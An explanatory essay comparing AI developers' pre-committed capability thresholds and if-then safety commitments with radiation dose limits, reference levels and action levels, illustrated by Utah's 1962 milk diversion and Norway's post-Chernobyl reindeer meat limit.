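# AI Capability Thresholds Compared with Radiation Dose Limits and Emergency Action Levels

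## What a pre-committed threshold is in radiation protection and in AI

A pre-committed threshold is a level, fixed before anyone reaches it, at which a stated action is to be taken. Radiation protection has relied on such levels for decades. Employers cap the dose a worker may receive in a year, and governments decide beforehand how much contamination will take milk off the market and how high a dose will start an evacuation. In 2023 developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) adopted a similar tool, the capability threshold. This is something a model can do, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, that a developer or a law has decided calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing or stealing the model and to stop the model from taking unauthorised action, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring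 how people use it and guarding the files that contain it.

Both fields set thresholds in advance for much the same reason. Whoever has to act when a threshold is reached will probably be short of information and may lose money or standing by acting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards for nuclear emergencies, requires emergency plans to contain criteria set in advance. *Criteria for Use in Preparedness and Response*, the IAEA's draft revision of a 2011 guide, explains that the urgent phase of an accident leaves little time to compare protective strategies, so governments should agree on a strategy beforehand. AI developers usually have more time, but the model that reaches a threshold is likely to be the one they most want to sell.

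### Dose, and two kinds of harm

Activity is the number of radioactive decays per second, measured in becquerels (Bq). Food limits use becquerels per kilogram or litre because a laboratory can measure activity in a food sample, such as milk. But a person's risk depends on how much energy the radiation deposits in the body. Absorbed dose measures that energy in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule per kilogram of tissue.

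Neutrons do more damage than X-rays that deliver the same energy, and some organs are more prone to cancer than others. Specialists therefore multiply absorbed dose by weighting factors for the type of radiation and for the organs it reaches. The result is the effective dose, measured in sieverts (Sv) or, usually, in thousandths of a sievert, called millisieverts (mSv). American regulators still use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv. *Background material for the development of radiation protection standards* (1960), a report by the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the US President, counts one rad (0.01 Gy) of X-rays as 1 rem and one rad of neutrons as 10 rem.

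For scale, the average person in the United States receives about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources combined, and a coast-to-coast flight adds about 0.035 mSv (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

Radiation harms people in two ways. At high doses it kills or disables so many cells in a tissue that the tissue stops working properly, causing injuries such as burns, cataracts and acute radiation sickness. These injuries appear only above a certain dose, because a critical number of cells has to fail before a doctor would notice anything, and they get worse as the dose rises further. For a short exposure of the whole body, the Federal Radiation Council gave figures of no detectable clinical effects below about 0.25 Gy, nausea and fatigue between 1 and 2 Gy, and death for roughly half of those exposed at about 4.5 Gy.

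Radiation can cause cancer by damaging the DNA of a single cell, which may give rise to a tumour years later. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Specialists call such effects stochastic, meaning that they occur by chance.

The hardest scientific question in the field is how likely these effects are at low doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent advisory body dating from 1928, and nearly every national radiation law follows its recommendations. It assumes that below about 100 mSv, any increase in dose, however small, raises the risk proportionally. This is called the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) puts the increase in risk at around 5% per sievert.

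The 5% figure comes from studies that have followed survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings for decades. The data ICRP used cover cancer deaths from 1950 to 1997 and new cancer cases from 1958 to 1998. Many survivors received a large dose all at once, whereas radiation workers receive small doses over years, and animal and cell experiments suggest that slow exposure does less harm. ICRP therefore halves the risk when it estimates the effect of low doses. It describes this factor of 2 as a broad whole-number judgement. A committee of the US National Academies looked at similar evidence in 2006 and chose 1.5, which on its own would raise the estimate for solid cancers by about a third.

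Nobody has shown directly that cancer risk stays proportional to dose at very low doses. ICRP thinks it unlikely that anyone will, because the extra cancers the linear model predicts there are too few to distinguish from other cancers. The French Academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold, a dose below which radiation causes no appreciable number of cancers. ICRP considered this and kept the linear model as a prudent basis for managing risk. It added that the risk coefficient applies to whole populations, not individuals, and that nobody should forecast deaths by multiplying tiny doses by millions of people.

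The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is still disputed. A presidential order of May 2025 called it flawed and told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider specific limits in its place. The NRC declined. In the rule it proposed in mid-2026, according to the American Institute of Physics, it still described LNT as the most appropriate basis for radiation protection and said there was no consensus on an alternative ready for regulatory use. The NRC did propose dropping a principle based on the model, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable even when they are already under the limit. Some epidemiologists object to that. Pappas cites recent large studies of nuclear workers that point to added cancer risk from low doses.

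The coefficient is easy to use. Take a worker who receives 20 mSv in a year:

0.02 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000.

That is the added lifetime chance of a fatal cancer from a single year's exposure. About 20% of people die of cancer anyway, so among 1,000 such workers, roughly 201 would be expected to die of cancer instead of 200. ICRP's more precise coefficient for adult workers, 4.2% per sievert, weights cancers by how deadly and disabling they are and gives a figure nearer 1 in 1,200. ICRP considers differences of that size unimportant in practice. At 5% per sievert, the added chance is 1 in 20,000 for 1 mSv and 1 in 200 for 100 mSv. This agrees with the NRC's calculation that 1 mSv every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, since seventy years at 1 mSv a year, multiplied by 5% per sievert, is 0.35%.

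In radiation biology, "threshold" usually means a dose below which a harm does not occur. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes that cancer has no such dose. A pre-committed threshold is a line that people draw and attach an action to. It need not mark a biological change. If the LNT model is right, 20 mSv has no kind of effect on the body that 19 mSv does not also have. From here on, "threshold" refers only to a pre-committed threshold.

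### Limits, reference levels and action levels

Radiation protection uses several kinds of pre-committed threshold, and a good deal of public confusion after accidents comes from mistaking one for another.

A dose limit is the legal maximum radiation dose a person may receive from controlled sources in normal operation. The international limit for workers is 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv, so a worker who receives 50 mSv in one year can receive only 50 mSv more over the other four. The limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year. ICRPaedia's reference page *Dose limits* describes limits as the strongest restriction on an individual's dose and notes that exceeding one breaks the regulations of most countries. The limits apply only to dose above the natural background, and they exclude medical treatment, where a cap could do a patient more harm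 than good. The international standard also requires doses to be kept below the limits where reasonable, so holding every worker at 19.9 mSv a year is not enough alone to meet it.

Biology alone could not determine the occupational limit of 20 mSv a year, because when risk rises in a straight line with dose, no dose stands out from its neighbours. The Health Physics Society's *On what basis are the occupational dose limits set to be higher* traces the reasoning. ICRP asked what total dose over a working life would be at the boundary of the acceptable and settled on 1 Sv, which corresponds to an added risk of about 5%. Spread over fifty years, that is 20 mSv a year. ICRP says openly that the choice involves social judgement and that other societies might judge differently. The limit therefore combines a measurement of risk with a decision about how much risk workers should have to bear, and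 readers can clearly distinguish the two.

A reference level is for situations in which the source is already out of control. After a reactor accident, authorities cannot enforce a 1 mSv limit, so they choose a dose to plan around, try to bring everyone below it, and give priority to the people who remain above it. For emergencies, the range is 20 to 100 mSv, received either at once or over a year. ICRP sets the maximum at 100 mSv because tissue damage becomes more likely above that dose and the cancer risk is already significant. Higher doses would be justified only for informed volunteers, and only for something like saving lives or preventing a disaster. The IAEA draft states that the reference level "is not a limit". If doses are higher than planned, someone should find out why, but in ICRP's view the regulator need not act on this alone.

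Reference levels are also meant to change as an accident progresses. *Radiological protection of people and the environment* (Kai, Homma and colleagues, 2020) draws on Chernobyl and Fukushima to divide a large accident into an early and an intermediate phase, which count as an emergency, and a long-term phase, which counts as living with an existing source. For emergency responders working away from the plant, Schneider (2022) gives ICRP's levels as no more than 100 mSv in the early phase, no more than 20 mSv a year in the intermediate phase, and a value in the lower half of the 1 to 20 mSv a year band in the long-term phase. Japan had no reference levels in its law before the Fukushima accident of 2011. The government adopted them for the public afterwards, according to the Ministry of the Environment's *Dose Limits* (2013). The method is to set an initial level and then lower it once almost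 nobody exceeds it.

The figure of 20 mSv a year is the limit on a radiation worker's average dose, the bottom of the range for a public emergency, and the top of the range for people who live with contamination afterwards. A reader who sees the figure without knowing which of these it refers to cannot tell whether someone has broken the law.

An action level pairs a protective step with the value that triggers it. The IAEA draft gives several, most of them derived from one another by simple fractions. If people would otherwise receive 100 mSv in the first seven days, governments should take urgent measures such as evacuation or sheltering. If radioactive iodine would give the thyroid 50 mSv in that week, they should hand out iodine tablets. A projected 100 mSv over the first year calls for slower measures such as relocation. Food restrictions begin at a tenth of that, 10 mSv in the first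 year, so that food and drink do not push the total from all exposures above 100 mSv. Restrictions on international trade in food begin at a hundredth, 1 mSv.

These doses are projections of what people will receive if nobody acts, so an emergency manager cannot read them off an instrument. The agency therefore has planners convert them, before any accident, into things people at the scene can observe, such as a dose rate above the ground, becquerels per litre of milk, or a damaged package with a radiation label. For reactors, the converted criteria are called emergency action levels. These are preset plant conditions or instrument readings that require the operator to declare a given class of emergency. The IAEA calls such criteria surrogates for dose. Some prompt action before any radiation has escaped, because an evacuation works best if it begins before the release.

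These categories have not always been so distinct. In 1960 the US Federal Radiation Council introduced the "Radiation Protection Guide", a dose that nobody should exceed "without careful consideration of the reasons for doing so". The guide did not prohibit higher doses or require any action beyond that consideration. The council's later protective action guides for food were closer to an action level.

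### The chain behind a capability threshold

AI has no standard unit of risk comparable to the sievert, so a developer that wants to set a threshold has to justify each step from a hypothetical harm to a specific safeguard.

An AI capability threshold begins with a threat scenario, such as a person with some undergraduate biology who wants to make a dangerous pathogen but lacks the practical know-how. The developer uses this scenario to describe an ability, in this case that the model could give such a person enough help to make success substantially more likely. The threshold is this verbal description, so whether a model meets it depends heavily on how "substantially" is interpreted.

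The next step is an evaluation, a test or expert study to judge whether the model has the ability. Staff may ask the model questions about laboratory technique, have specialists try to extract a workable plan from it, or run a trial in which some novices get the model's help and others get only a search engine. These are surrogates for the scenario itself, which can't be tested because that would mean letting a volunteer finish the weapon. Similarly, a reading on a reactor gauge is a surrogate for the dose in a village downwind.

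Engineers can calculate, with error bars, how much radiation a given reactor failure would release and what dose would follow, and ICRP's risk coefficients then give a rough probability of cancer from that dose. No one has a comparable coefficient for converting a score of 80% on a virology test into a probability of an attack. The test score also depends on the testers' skill and effort, whereas a worker's dose does not depend on who reads the dosimeter. A model may fail a task on the first day and succeed a month later, after someone has given it better tools or instructions, so a weak result can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find it.

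So a person or committee has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, and often they cannot tell. Some developers then make a precautionary determination, treating the model as having reached the threshold because they cannot rule it out. This resembles an emergency planner ordering an evacuation based on the state of the reactor, without waiting for a radiation reading in the town. If the model was harmless, the developer takes on an unnecessary burden. Less obviously, a developer that acts on "cannot rule out" never has to establish what the model can actually do, and the threshold stays vague.

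The last part is the safeguard, which the developer is supposed to have ready by the time the model is judged to have crossed the threshold. Refusal training and monitoring are meant to keep novices from getting the model's help with pathogens, and security controls are meant to keep thieves from obtaining a copy without those restrictions. If the safeguards are not ready, the stricter policies call for the developer to delay release or even pause further training.

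Two other kinds of AI threshold apply at different points in the chain. A compute threshold uses the amount of calculation that went into training the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a proxy for ability. Legislators favor it because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept. It would come before the chain and provide a reason for setting the capability threshold at a particular level. The 5% over a working life provides that reason for the dose limit, but most capability thresholds have no equivalent.

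### From the first policies to Seoul

Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the same month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea that a developer should state what level of capability it can handle with its present protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improved. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

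Such promises are generally called "if-then commitments". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which circulated as a draft in October 2023, used the term when urging companies to state which safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous capabilities in their systems. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the fullest account. On this account, part of the appeal is that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Sceptics give up little by promising to act on an event they do not expect. This is a political advantage but also a weakness, because people who made the promise when the event seemed remote have much more to give up by keeping it once the event is close.

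On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Among them were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to assess whether a model had crossed one or was close to crossing one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

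The commitments were voluntary and let each of the sixteen signatory companies set its own thresholds. A company could define them by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. It was to take input from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate". No body in AI had the role that ICRP has in radiation protection, and the commitments did not create one.

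### Four parts of any threshold

A pre-committed threshold in either field has four parts: the quantity measured, the trigger value or description, the action to take when it is reached, and the people who may change the trigger.

| Threshold | Quantity measured | Trigger | Action | Who may change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limit for the public | Yearly dose from controlled sources, above natural background | 1 mSv | The operator must keep exposure below it | National legislators or regulators, usually on ICRP's advice |
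| Reference level in an emergency | Dose that remains after protective measures | A chosen value from 20 to 100 mSv | Authorities give priority to people above it | The government or regulator, even during the emergency |
| Action level for urgent protection | Dose projected for the first seven days, through surrogates such as dose rate | 100 mSv | Authorities evacuate or shelter people | The government, with arrangements made beforehand for revising the surrogates |
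| Capability threshold in a company's policy | Evaluation results and expert opinion | A described ability | The developer adds safeguards or holds the model back | The developer |

The parts are worth considering separately because one can fail while the others work. An instrument can give the wrong reading, or an evaluation can miss an ability, so that nobody knows the threshold has been reached. A trigger can be so loosely worded that two careful people disagree about whether a model has met it. The action may be too vague to enforce, as with the "careful consideration" of 1960, or so burdensome that nobody carries it out.

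Changes to the trigger are harder to judge, because radiation protection treats many of them as good practice. In 2007 ICRP recommended a yearly limit of 150 mSv for the lens of a worker's eye and said that new data were on the way. After reviewing the evidence on tissue damage, the commission lowered the limit to its current 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, according to ICRPaedia. The IAEA also requires governments to arrange in advance how they will revise their operational criteria as conditions evolve during an accident, so a change made mid-accident may be part of the original plan.

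A change to a threshold may also mean that the people in charge are backing away from their commitment. To judge whether they are, one has to know how they set the threshold, whether they took the promised action when they reached it, and how they changed the threshold afterwards. It also matters when the change was made and who made it. A government that relaxes a dose limit during an accident relaxes it for workers at someone else's plant, and usually has to do so publicly by amending a rule. A developer that rewrites a capability threshold is changing a rule that binds only itself, often while it is already testing its next model.

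## Food limits exceeded in Utah in 1962 and Norway in 1986

In August 1962 health officials in Utah persuaded dairy farmers to change how they produced or sold about two-thirds of Salt Lake City's milk, because radioactive iodine from nuclear tests was about to push residents' exposure past a federal guide. The council that wrote the guide then announced that officials should not have used it that way. In June 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, Norway set a limit for radioactive caesium in food. By November the government knew that most of the country's reindeer meat would exceed it, and raised the limit for reindeer tenfold. In both countries the authorities had arguments for tolerating more contamination than the original guide or limit allowed, some of which predated the contamination and some of which appeared only when keeping to the guide or limit became expensive.

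### The 1961 guides for iodine-131

Nuclear fission produces iodine-131, which loses half its activity about every eight days. When fallout settles on pasture, cows pass the iodine into their milk within hours. In people who drink the milk, the thyroid, a gland in the neck, concentrates the iodine. A one-year-old's thyroid takes up about the same share of the iodine as an adult's but weighs 2 grams instead of 20, so the same quantity of milk gives it ten times the dose.

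In September 1961 the Federal Radiation Council added guides for the public's thyroid dose to its general guides from 1960. It set 1.5 rem a year for any individual and 0.5 rem a year for the average of an exposed group. Officials can rarely find out how much iodine a particular child has swallowed, so they would use the group average, assuming that most people receive no more than three times that average.

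The council started from its guide for radiation workers, which allowed the thyroid 30 rem a year. Dividing by ten, as it had done for the whole body, gave 3 rem for the public. But doctors had found thyroid cancer in children after X-ray doses as low as about 150 rem, and had seen similar effects in adults only at much higher doses, so the public limit had to be below 3 rem. It could be above the whole-body guide of 0.5 rem, since a dose to one gland does less harm than the same dose to the entire body. The council chose 1.5 rem as much because nuclear operations could generally stay under it without much difficulty as because children were more sensitive to radiation.

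The council then converted the dose into a daily intake of iodine-131, which a laboratory could measure. It calculated that an infant who swallowed 80 picocuries (about 3 Bq) a day would receive 0.5 rem in a year, and rounded 80 up to 100 because the data did not justify more precision. It used that value to set three ranges of daily intake, each with its own response.

| Range | Iodine-131 swallowed per day, group average | Response |
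|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 10 picocuries | Enough monitoring to confirm that intakes are as low as calculated |
| II | 10 to 100 picocuries | Active monitoring, and routine control to keep the average from rising above this range |
| III | 100 to 1,000 picocuries | Evaluation against the yearly guide and, if necessary, measures to bring intake down to Range II or lower |

The guide applied to the average over about a year, so a few weeks in Range III did not necessarily exceed it. If intake was climbing steeply within Range III, though, the council recommended strong and prompt action, and said that removing contaminated foods from the diet might become necessary. It left federal agencies to work out how much iodine in a litre of milk should prompt that step.

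### Salt Lake City's milk

Fallout had already pushed intakes into Range III the previous autumn. *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, the record of congressional hearings in June 1962, estimates that average intakes were above 100 picocuries a day for parts of September 1961 to January 1962, but that the yearly average stayed in Range II or lower at every monitoring station and the average infant received about 0.16 rem.

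Between 6 and 17 July 1962 the United States set off five nuclear devices in Nevada. The largest, a 100-kiloton underground shot called Sedan, tested nuclear explosives for excavation. On 7 July Robert Pendleton of the University of Utah was measuring background radiation with students near Salt Lake City when a dusty cloud arrived and the readings rose to about 100 times normal. *Differential Accumulation of I131 from Local Fallout in People and Milk* reports that on 15 July Pendleton, Mays and colleagues found more than 2,000 picocuries of iodine-131 per litre in milk from several farms. They told the state health department the next day and suggested turning the most contaminated milk into cheese or powder, which dairies could store until the iodine decayed. By then people had drunk only about 5% of the iodine they would eventually get from the July tests.

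The state did not act until August. A daily intake of 100 picocuries adds up to 36,500 in a year, a total that officials, reporters and residents had come to regard as a limit. In *Protective and Remedial Measures Taken Following Three Incidents of Fallout*, Dunning (1968), an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the Nevada test site, puts the running total for Salt Lake City at 27,000 picocuries by the end of July. The amount of iodine in each litre had been falling since about 25 July, but the total could only go up, and the press was demanding action.

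State and city health officials met with the milk industry, and starting in early August, 285 of the area's 759 producers put their cows on dry feed and 211 sent their milk to be made into other products. The changes affected 53,000 of the area's 77,000 gallons of milk a day. Some families switched to powdered milk, and others stopped giving milk to their children. The total for the year was 37,040 picocuries, about 1.5% above the supposed limit. Mays (1966), in *Thyroid Irradiation in Utah Infants Exposed to Iodine 131*, calls this effort the first official attempt in the United States to keep people from consuming food contaminated by fallout.

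The attempt achieved little. According to Pendleton and colleagues, people had already taken in more than 80% of the iodine by the time the state made its recommendations. As far as the team could learn from farmers, few kept their cows on stored feed for longer than a day or two, and many switched to hay that had been growing or drying in the fields when the fallout came down. Some of that hay was more contaminated than the grass. A total that builds up over a year is a poor trigger for action on a substance with a half-life of eight days, because most of the exposure is over before the total comes near the limit. Officials could have acted sooner on a forecast. In *Protection Against I-131 in Utah*, Thompson, who was Utah's director of public health, and his coauthors Winn and Thatcher later calculated that a week into such an episode the milk is at about 75% of its peak contamination,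 while 80% of the intake is still to come.

The federal response was contradictory. On 17 August the US Public Health Service stated that Utah had acted on the council's guides, which the President had accepted the previous September. In a letter to Congress dated the same day, the council wrote that it had not meant its guides to set the point where protective measures begin or what those measures should be. On 29 August it wrote again to say that some areas had taken "premature action", which it would not have recommended. The Washington Post ran a headline about states being chided for acting too soon.

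Both statements of 17 August came from the same department, since the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare was responsible for the Public Health Service and also chaired the council. The council's other members included the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, so some of the people interpreting the guide headed the organisations with the most to lose if states began restricting food because of test fallout.

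### The protective action guide of 1964

In July 1964 the Federal Radiation Council published a second kind of threshold, the protective action guide, for radioactive material that has already escaped. Intervention becomes worthwhile when the dose people would be expected to receive without it reaches this level. For iodine-131 the council chose 30 rads to the thyroid of an individual. Where officials could estimate only an average dose, they were to use 10 rads for a group of one-year-olds with much the same milk supply. For this isotope 1 rad is equivalent to 1 rem, so these figures can be compared directly with the 1961 figures.

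The council reached the new figure by weighing the dose that an action would avert against all the action's drawbacks, which included long-distance transport of milk, poorer quality, shortages, and damage to people's eating habits. Diverting milk for 15 to 20 days averts about 90% of the dose still to come, but if diversion starts ten days after the fallout, it averts much less than half of the total dose. The council looked mainly at two measures, moving cows to stored feed and replacing contaminated fresh milk with clean milk, and concluded that neither would usually be justified below 30 rads.

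The council noted that X-ray doses associated with thyroid cancer in children began at about 150 rads, and that X-rays seemed to be 5 to 15 times as effective as iodine-131 in causing biological changes. It showed no calculation leading from those observations to 30 rads. The guide was also flexible. Officials could reasonably start diverting milk at a lower dose where dairies already routinely moved surplus milk into processing, because diversion would cost little there. They could wait for a higher dose if only drastic measures would work.

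Utah makes a good test case because Pendleton's team had measured milk from 39 farms. For a person drinking a litre a day, they estimated an average intake of 58,000 picocuries from the July fallout, and 800,000 at the most contaminated farm. They converted intake into dose as follows:

dose in rads = 15 × intake in microcuries × share reaching the thyroid × effective half-life in days ÷ thyroid weight in grams

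One microcurie is a million picocuries. For an infant at the worst farm, with 30% of the iodine reaching a 2-gram thyroid and an effective half-life of 7.6 days, that gives

15 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 7.6 ÷ 2 ≈ 14 rads.

The same calculation for the average intake gives about 1 rad. *Iodine-131 in Utah during July and August 1962*, published in *Science* in 1963, also gives both doses.

| | Group average | Individual |
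|---|---|---|
| Estimated dose to Utah infants from the July 1962 fallout | About 1 rad | 14 rads, at the worst farm |
| Guide of 1961 | 0.5 rem a year | 1.5 rem a year |
| Protective action guide of 1964 | 10 rads | 30 rads |

The average dose was twice the 1961 guide for groups and a tenth of the 1964 value. The highest individual dose was about nine times the 1961 guide for individuals and just under half the 1964 value. Utah therefore had good reason to act under the 1961 guides but not under the 1964 values.

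These doses are estimates, not measurements of infants. The 14 rads would apply to a child who drank a litre a day from one particular farm, and the average was taken over farms, which Pendleton's team warned might not match the average for the population. Mays later put the statewide figure at 0.63 to 0.77 rads. The lower figure comes from the Salt Lake City total of about 37,000 picocuries. That total is barely over the supposed limit, but the dose is a quarter above the 0.5 rem that the limit was meant to represent, because the council rounded 80 picocuries up to 100. The choice of group also matters. If an official had treated the infants who drank from the worst farm as a separate group, their average of 14 rads would have exceeded even the 10 rads of 1964.

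### What the council had written before the fallout

Parts of the 1961 report, issued ten months before the July tests, support the council's later position. The report described its guides as suitable for normal peacetime operations and said that accidents might call for separate guides for drastic steps such as evacuating people or condemning food. It also listed factors to weigh before condemning a food, including its nutritional importance, the availability of substitutes and the effort required.

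Other parts of the 1961 report are hard to reconcile with what the council told Congress in August 1962. The report named fallout from nuclear explosions, along with releases from reactor fuel, as the main current concern with iodine-131. Its stated purpose was to set out a philosophy for the "types of actions appropriate for the different ranges of intake", but the council now denied that the guides indicated any kind of action. Separate guides for emergencies did not yet exist, so Utah's officials used the only set of federal numbers they had, which came with responses attached. The emergency value of 30 rads, twenty times the 1961 guide for individuals, came in 1964.

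Dunning says the episode happened because people, without advice to the contrary, mistook a guide for a "limit" or a "danger level." This explanation is fair to the council's intentions, but the advice came only after the state had acted.

Pendleton and colleagues objected to the policy itself. The council's chairman had said that it did not recommend protective action "under present circumstances". They replied that present circumstances in Utah included more tests, larger explosions and a good chance of repeated contamination. They wanted a simple local trigger and proposed diverting any milk above 1,000 picocuries per litre. They estimated that an episode peaking at that level would use up about a third of the yearly guide. In its 1964 guide, the council partly accepted their point about repetition. It assumed that contamination in a given area was unlikely, but said that places facing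 a substantial chance of another event within a year or two needed special consideration, with the doses from all the events added together.

Utah had received worse fallout before 1962, but nobody was measuring iodine in milk at the time. Mays cites an estimate by Harold Knapp, formerly of the Atomic Energy Commission, that a single test in May 1953 gave infants in the town of St. George thyroid doses of 120 to 440 rads. The lowest figure is four times the 1964 guide. Critics in Deseret News' *Film manufacturers told of 50s fallout while public was not* (1997) contrasted American practice with that of Britain, which had ordered milk destroyed after a fire at a nuclear plant in 1957. They also recalled the council's argument in 1962 that taking milk off the market might do more harm than good.

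Utah kept using the 1961 guides, and its board of health formally adopted them in 1963 as the basis for action, though not the only criterion. Thompson and colleagues wrote that the state had no choice until someone produced better guides. They had tried to devise better numbers themselves, without much success. For any precise level of iodine, they wrote, they knew from experience of a real situation in which acting at that level would be unacceptable or even ridiculous. They had also found it harder to decide when to stop acting than when to start. Milk producers, processors and health agencies had borne the costs in 1962, and the Utah officials doubted that this arrangement could work again.

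### Norway's limit for reindeer meat

Norway had no limits for radioactivity in food when the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. According to *Regulatory and Practical Approach for Management of Reindeer in Norway* (Liland, 2016), the authorities issued temporary limits in May. In June they set limits of 600 Bq/kg for caesium-134 and caesium-137 combined in basic foods, and 370 Bq/kg in milk and infant food. They set these limits in a hurry, but before that year's main reindeer slaughter in autumn and winter.

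Reindeer graze on wild pasture and eat lichen in winter, when their caesium levels are highest. Norwegian scientists had known since the weapons tests of the 1960s that the animals were vulnerable to fallout, and had monitored herders in the north since 1965. In July 1986 they found up to 90,000 Bq/kg in reindeer meat, 150 times the new limit.

At first Norway enforced the limit. Skuterud reports in *Lessons learned from post Chernobyl measures and stakeholder involvement in Norway* that the government condemned all 545 tonnes of reindeer meat from the centre and south of the country. It had already decided on 31 July to compensate every producer for losses caused by such measures. Herders slaughtered as usual to keep their herds from growing too large, then watched the authorities throw the meat away.

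In November slaughtering began in northern Norway, which produces about 70% of the country's reindeer meat. Fallout had been much lighter there, but the animals still generally exceeded the limit of 600 Bq/kg. Keeping that limit would have meant condemning about 85% of national production, and on 20 November the authorities raised it to 6,000 Bq/kg. Reindeer in central and southern Norway averaged 50,000 to 60,000 Bq/kg that winter, so the new limit allowed northern meat to be sold but at first did little for herders in the areas with the most fallout. In July 1987 the authorities extended the higher limit to game and wild freshwater fish.

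Officials justified the increase partly by the cost of destroying so much meat and partly by the effect on the Sami, an indigenous people whose livelihood and culture centre on reindeer herding. In Liland's account, a limit of 600 Bq/kg would have ended reindeer herding in Norway and, with it, Sami culture. Officials also argued that most Norwegians ate very little reindeer meat; average consumption was about half a kilogram a year.

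That last argument is easy to check. Komperød, Østmo and colleagues (2026), in *Radioaktivitet i norsk mat*, a report from the Norwegian radiation authority, equate an intake of 80,000 Bq of caesium-137 a year with a dose of 1 mSv. If all the meat was exactly at the new limit, the occasional eater's dose was:

0.5 kg × 6,000 Bq/kg = 3,000 Bq

3,000 Bq ÷ 80,000 Bq per mSv ≈ 0.04 mSv a year.

This dose is about the same as that from one coast-to-coast flight in the United States. At the old limit it would have been 0.004 mSv. Both doses are well below Norway's target for the public, which Liland gives as below 5 mSv in the first year and below 1 mSv in each later year.

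The dose is much higher for someone who eats reindeer as a staple. Suppose a herder ate 55 kg of it a year, as much as the average Norwegian adult now eats of all kinds of meat. At 6,000 Bq/kg, that would give about 4 mSv a year. At 50,000 Bq/kg, a typical level in the south that first winter, it would give about 34 mSv, well above the average annual dose that international rules allow a radiation worker.

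### Separate measures for the herders

The 6,000 Bq/kg limit applied to meat on sale, and Skuterud points out that the authorities did not mean it for herding families. The health directorate published a leaflet of dietary advice for these families in Norwegian and two Sami languages. It advised adults to take in no more than 400,000 Bq (about 5 mSv) in the first year after the accident and 80,000 Bq (about 1 mSv) in each later year. Pregnant and nursing women and children under two were to stay below half those amounts. The leaflet also explained how much meat or fish a person could eat at each level of contamination, and how to remove some of the caesium by salting meat or throwing away the broth.

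*The co-expertise experience in Norway after the Chornobyl accident* (Tomkiv, Oughton and Skuterud, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the other measures. The government supplied southern herders with cleaner meat from the north. Until 2007 it also made yearly payments to families whose own reindeer exceeded 600 Bq/kg, so that they could buy other food or reduce the contamination in their animals. The old limit therefore remained the standard for meat that herders ate themselves, while 6,000 Bq/kg applied to meat sold in shops.

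Staff also learned to measure caesium in live animals, so that herders could slaughter the less contaminated ones and put the rest on uncontaminated feed for a time. Most herders found it simpler to slaughter in autumn, when caesium levels were a quarter to a third of winter levels, and received compensation for the weight the animals had not yet gained. From spring 1987 the radiation authority offered to measure the caesium in herders' bodies, and many herders came to value the results as proof that their efforts were working.

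Some of the measures did not suit the people they were meant to help. Northern meat arrived without the blood, organs and hides that southern Sami families used for food and handicrafts. Many herders disliked the autumn slaughter because calves were still close to their mothers. The payment for an alternative diet, 2,000 kroner per person a year, was too small for a household that depended on reindeer. Families in the most affected districts followed the dietary advice for 16 to 18 months and then began returning to their usual food, encouraged by their success with clean feed.

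### The case for 6,000 and its critics

Norway's reasons for giving reindeer meat its own limit arose at different times. In June 1986, Norwegians already ate very little reindeer meat, and scientists already knew how readily the animals accumulate caesium. Either fact could have led the authorities to set a separate limit from the start. Instead they applied the limit for basic foods and cited low consumption only when 85% of production was about to exceed it. Concern for Sami culture and the cost of condemning the meat became pressing at the same time. Liland does not say when officials adopted the dose target, so it is unclear whether that part of the justification predated the measurements.

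The argument from low consumption is sound, although it came late. A food limit is an indirect way to limit dose, which also depends on how much people eat. The higher limit allowed an ordinary consumer about another 0.03 mSv a year, and the people it would have endangered had separate advice and money to follow it. But herders might follow the limit for meat on sale instead of the advice. Many herders in Sweden did treat the Swedish sale limit as their personal safety limit, according to research that Tomkiv and colleagues cite.

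The national herders' association supported the increase, but several southern Sami did not. Some suspected that the government wanted to save on compensation. Others asked how meat that had been a health hazard in October could be safe in December, when Sweden still allowed only 300 Bq/kg. They also pointed out that reindeer had often exceeded these limits before Chernobyl and no one had objected. They thought the larger northern group, which dominated the association, had pushed for a limit that its own meat would meet.

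The suspicion about money had some basis. Skuterud, writing from inside the radiation authority, openly describes the increase as a cost-effective measure, and it meant the state did not have to compensate herders for most of the northern production. But the doses at stake were so small that the state could save money and still protect consumers. The loss of credibility may have been the more lasting harm. Skuterud observes that the authorities had shown they could "manipulate" the level, which made the contamination seem less serious to people whose problem was defined by that level.

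Accounts differ on how much the authorities consulted people outside government. Liland describes a meeting with Sami people in their district and consultations with the industry and the herders' associations before the 1986 decision. Skuterud writes that only government agencies had a formal part in decisions about the limits.

### From 3,000 to no limit

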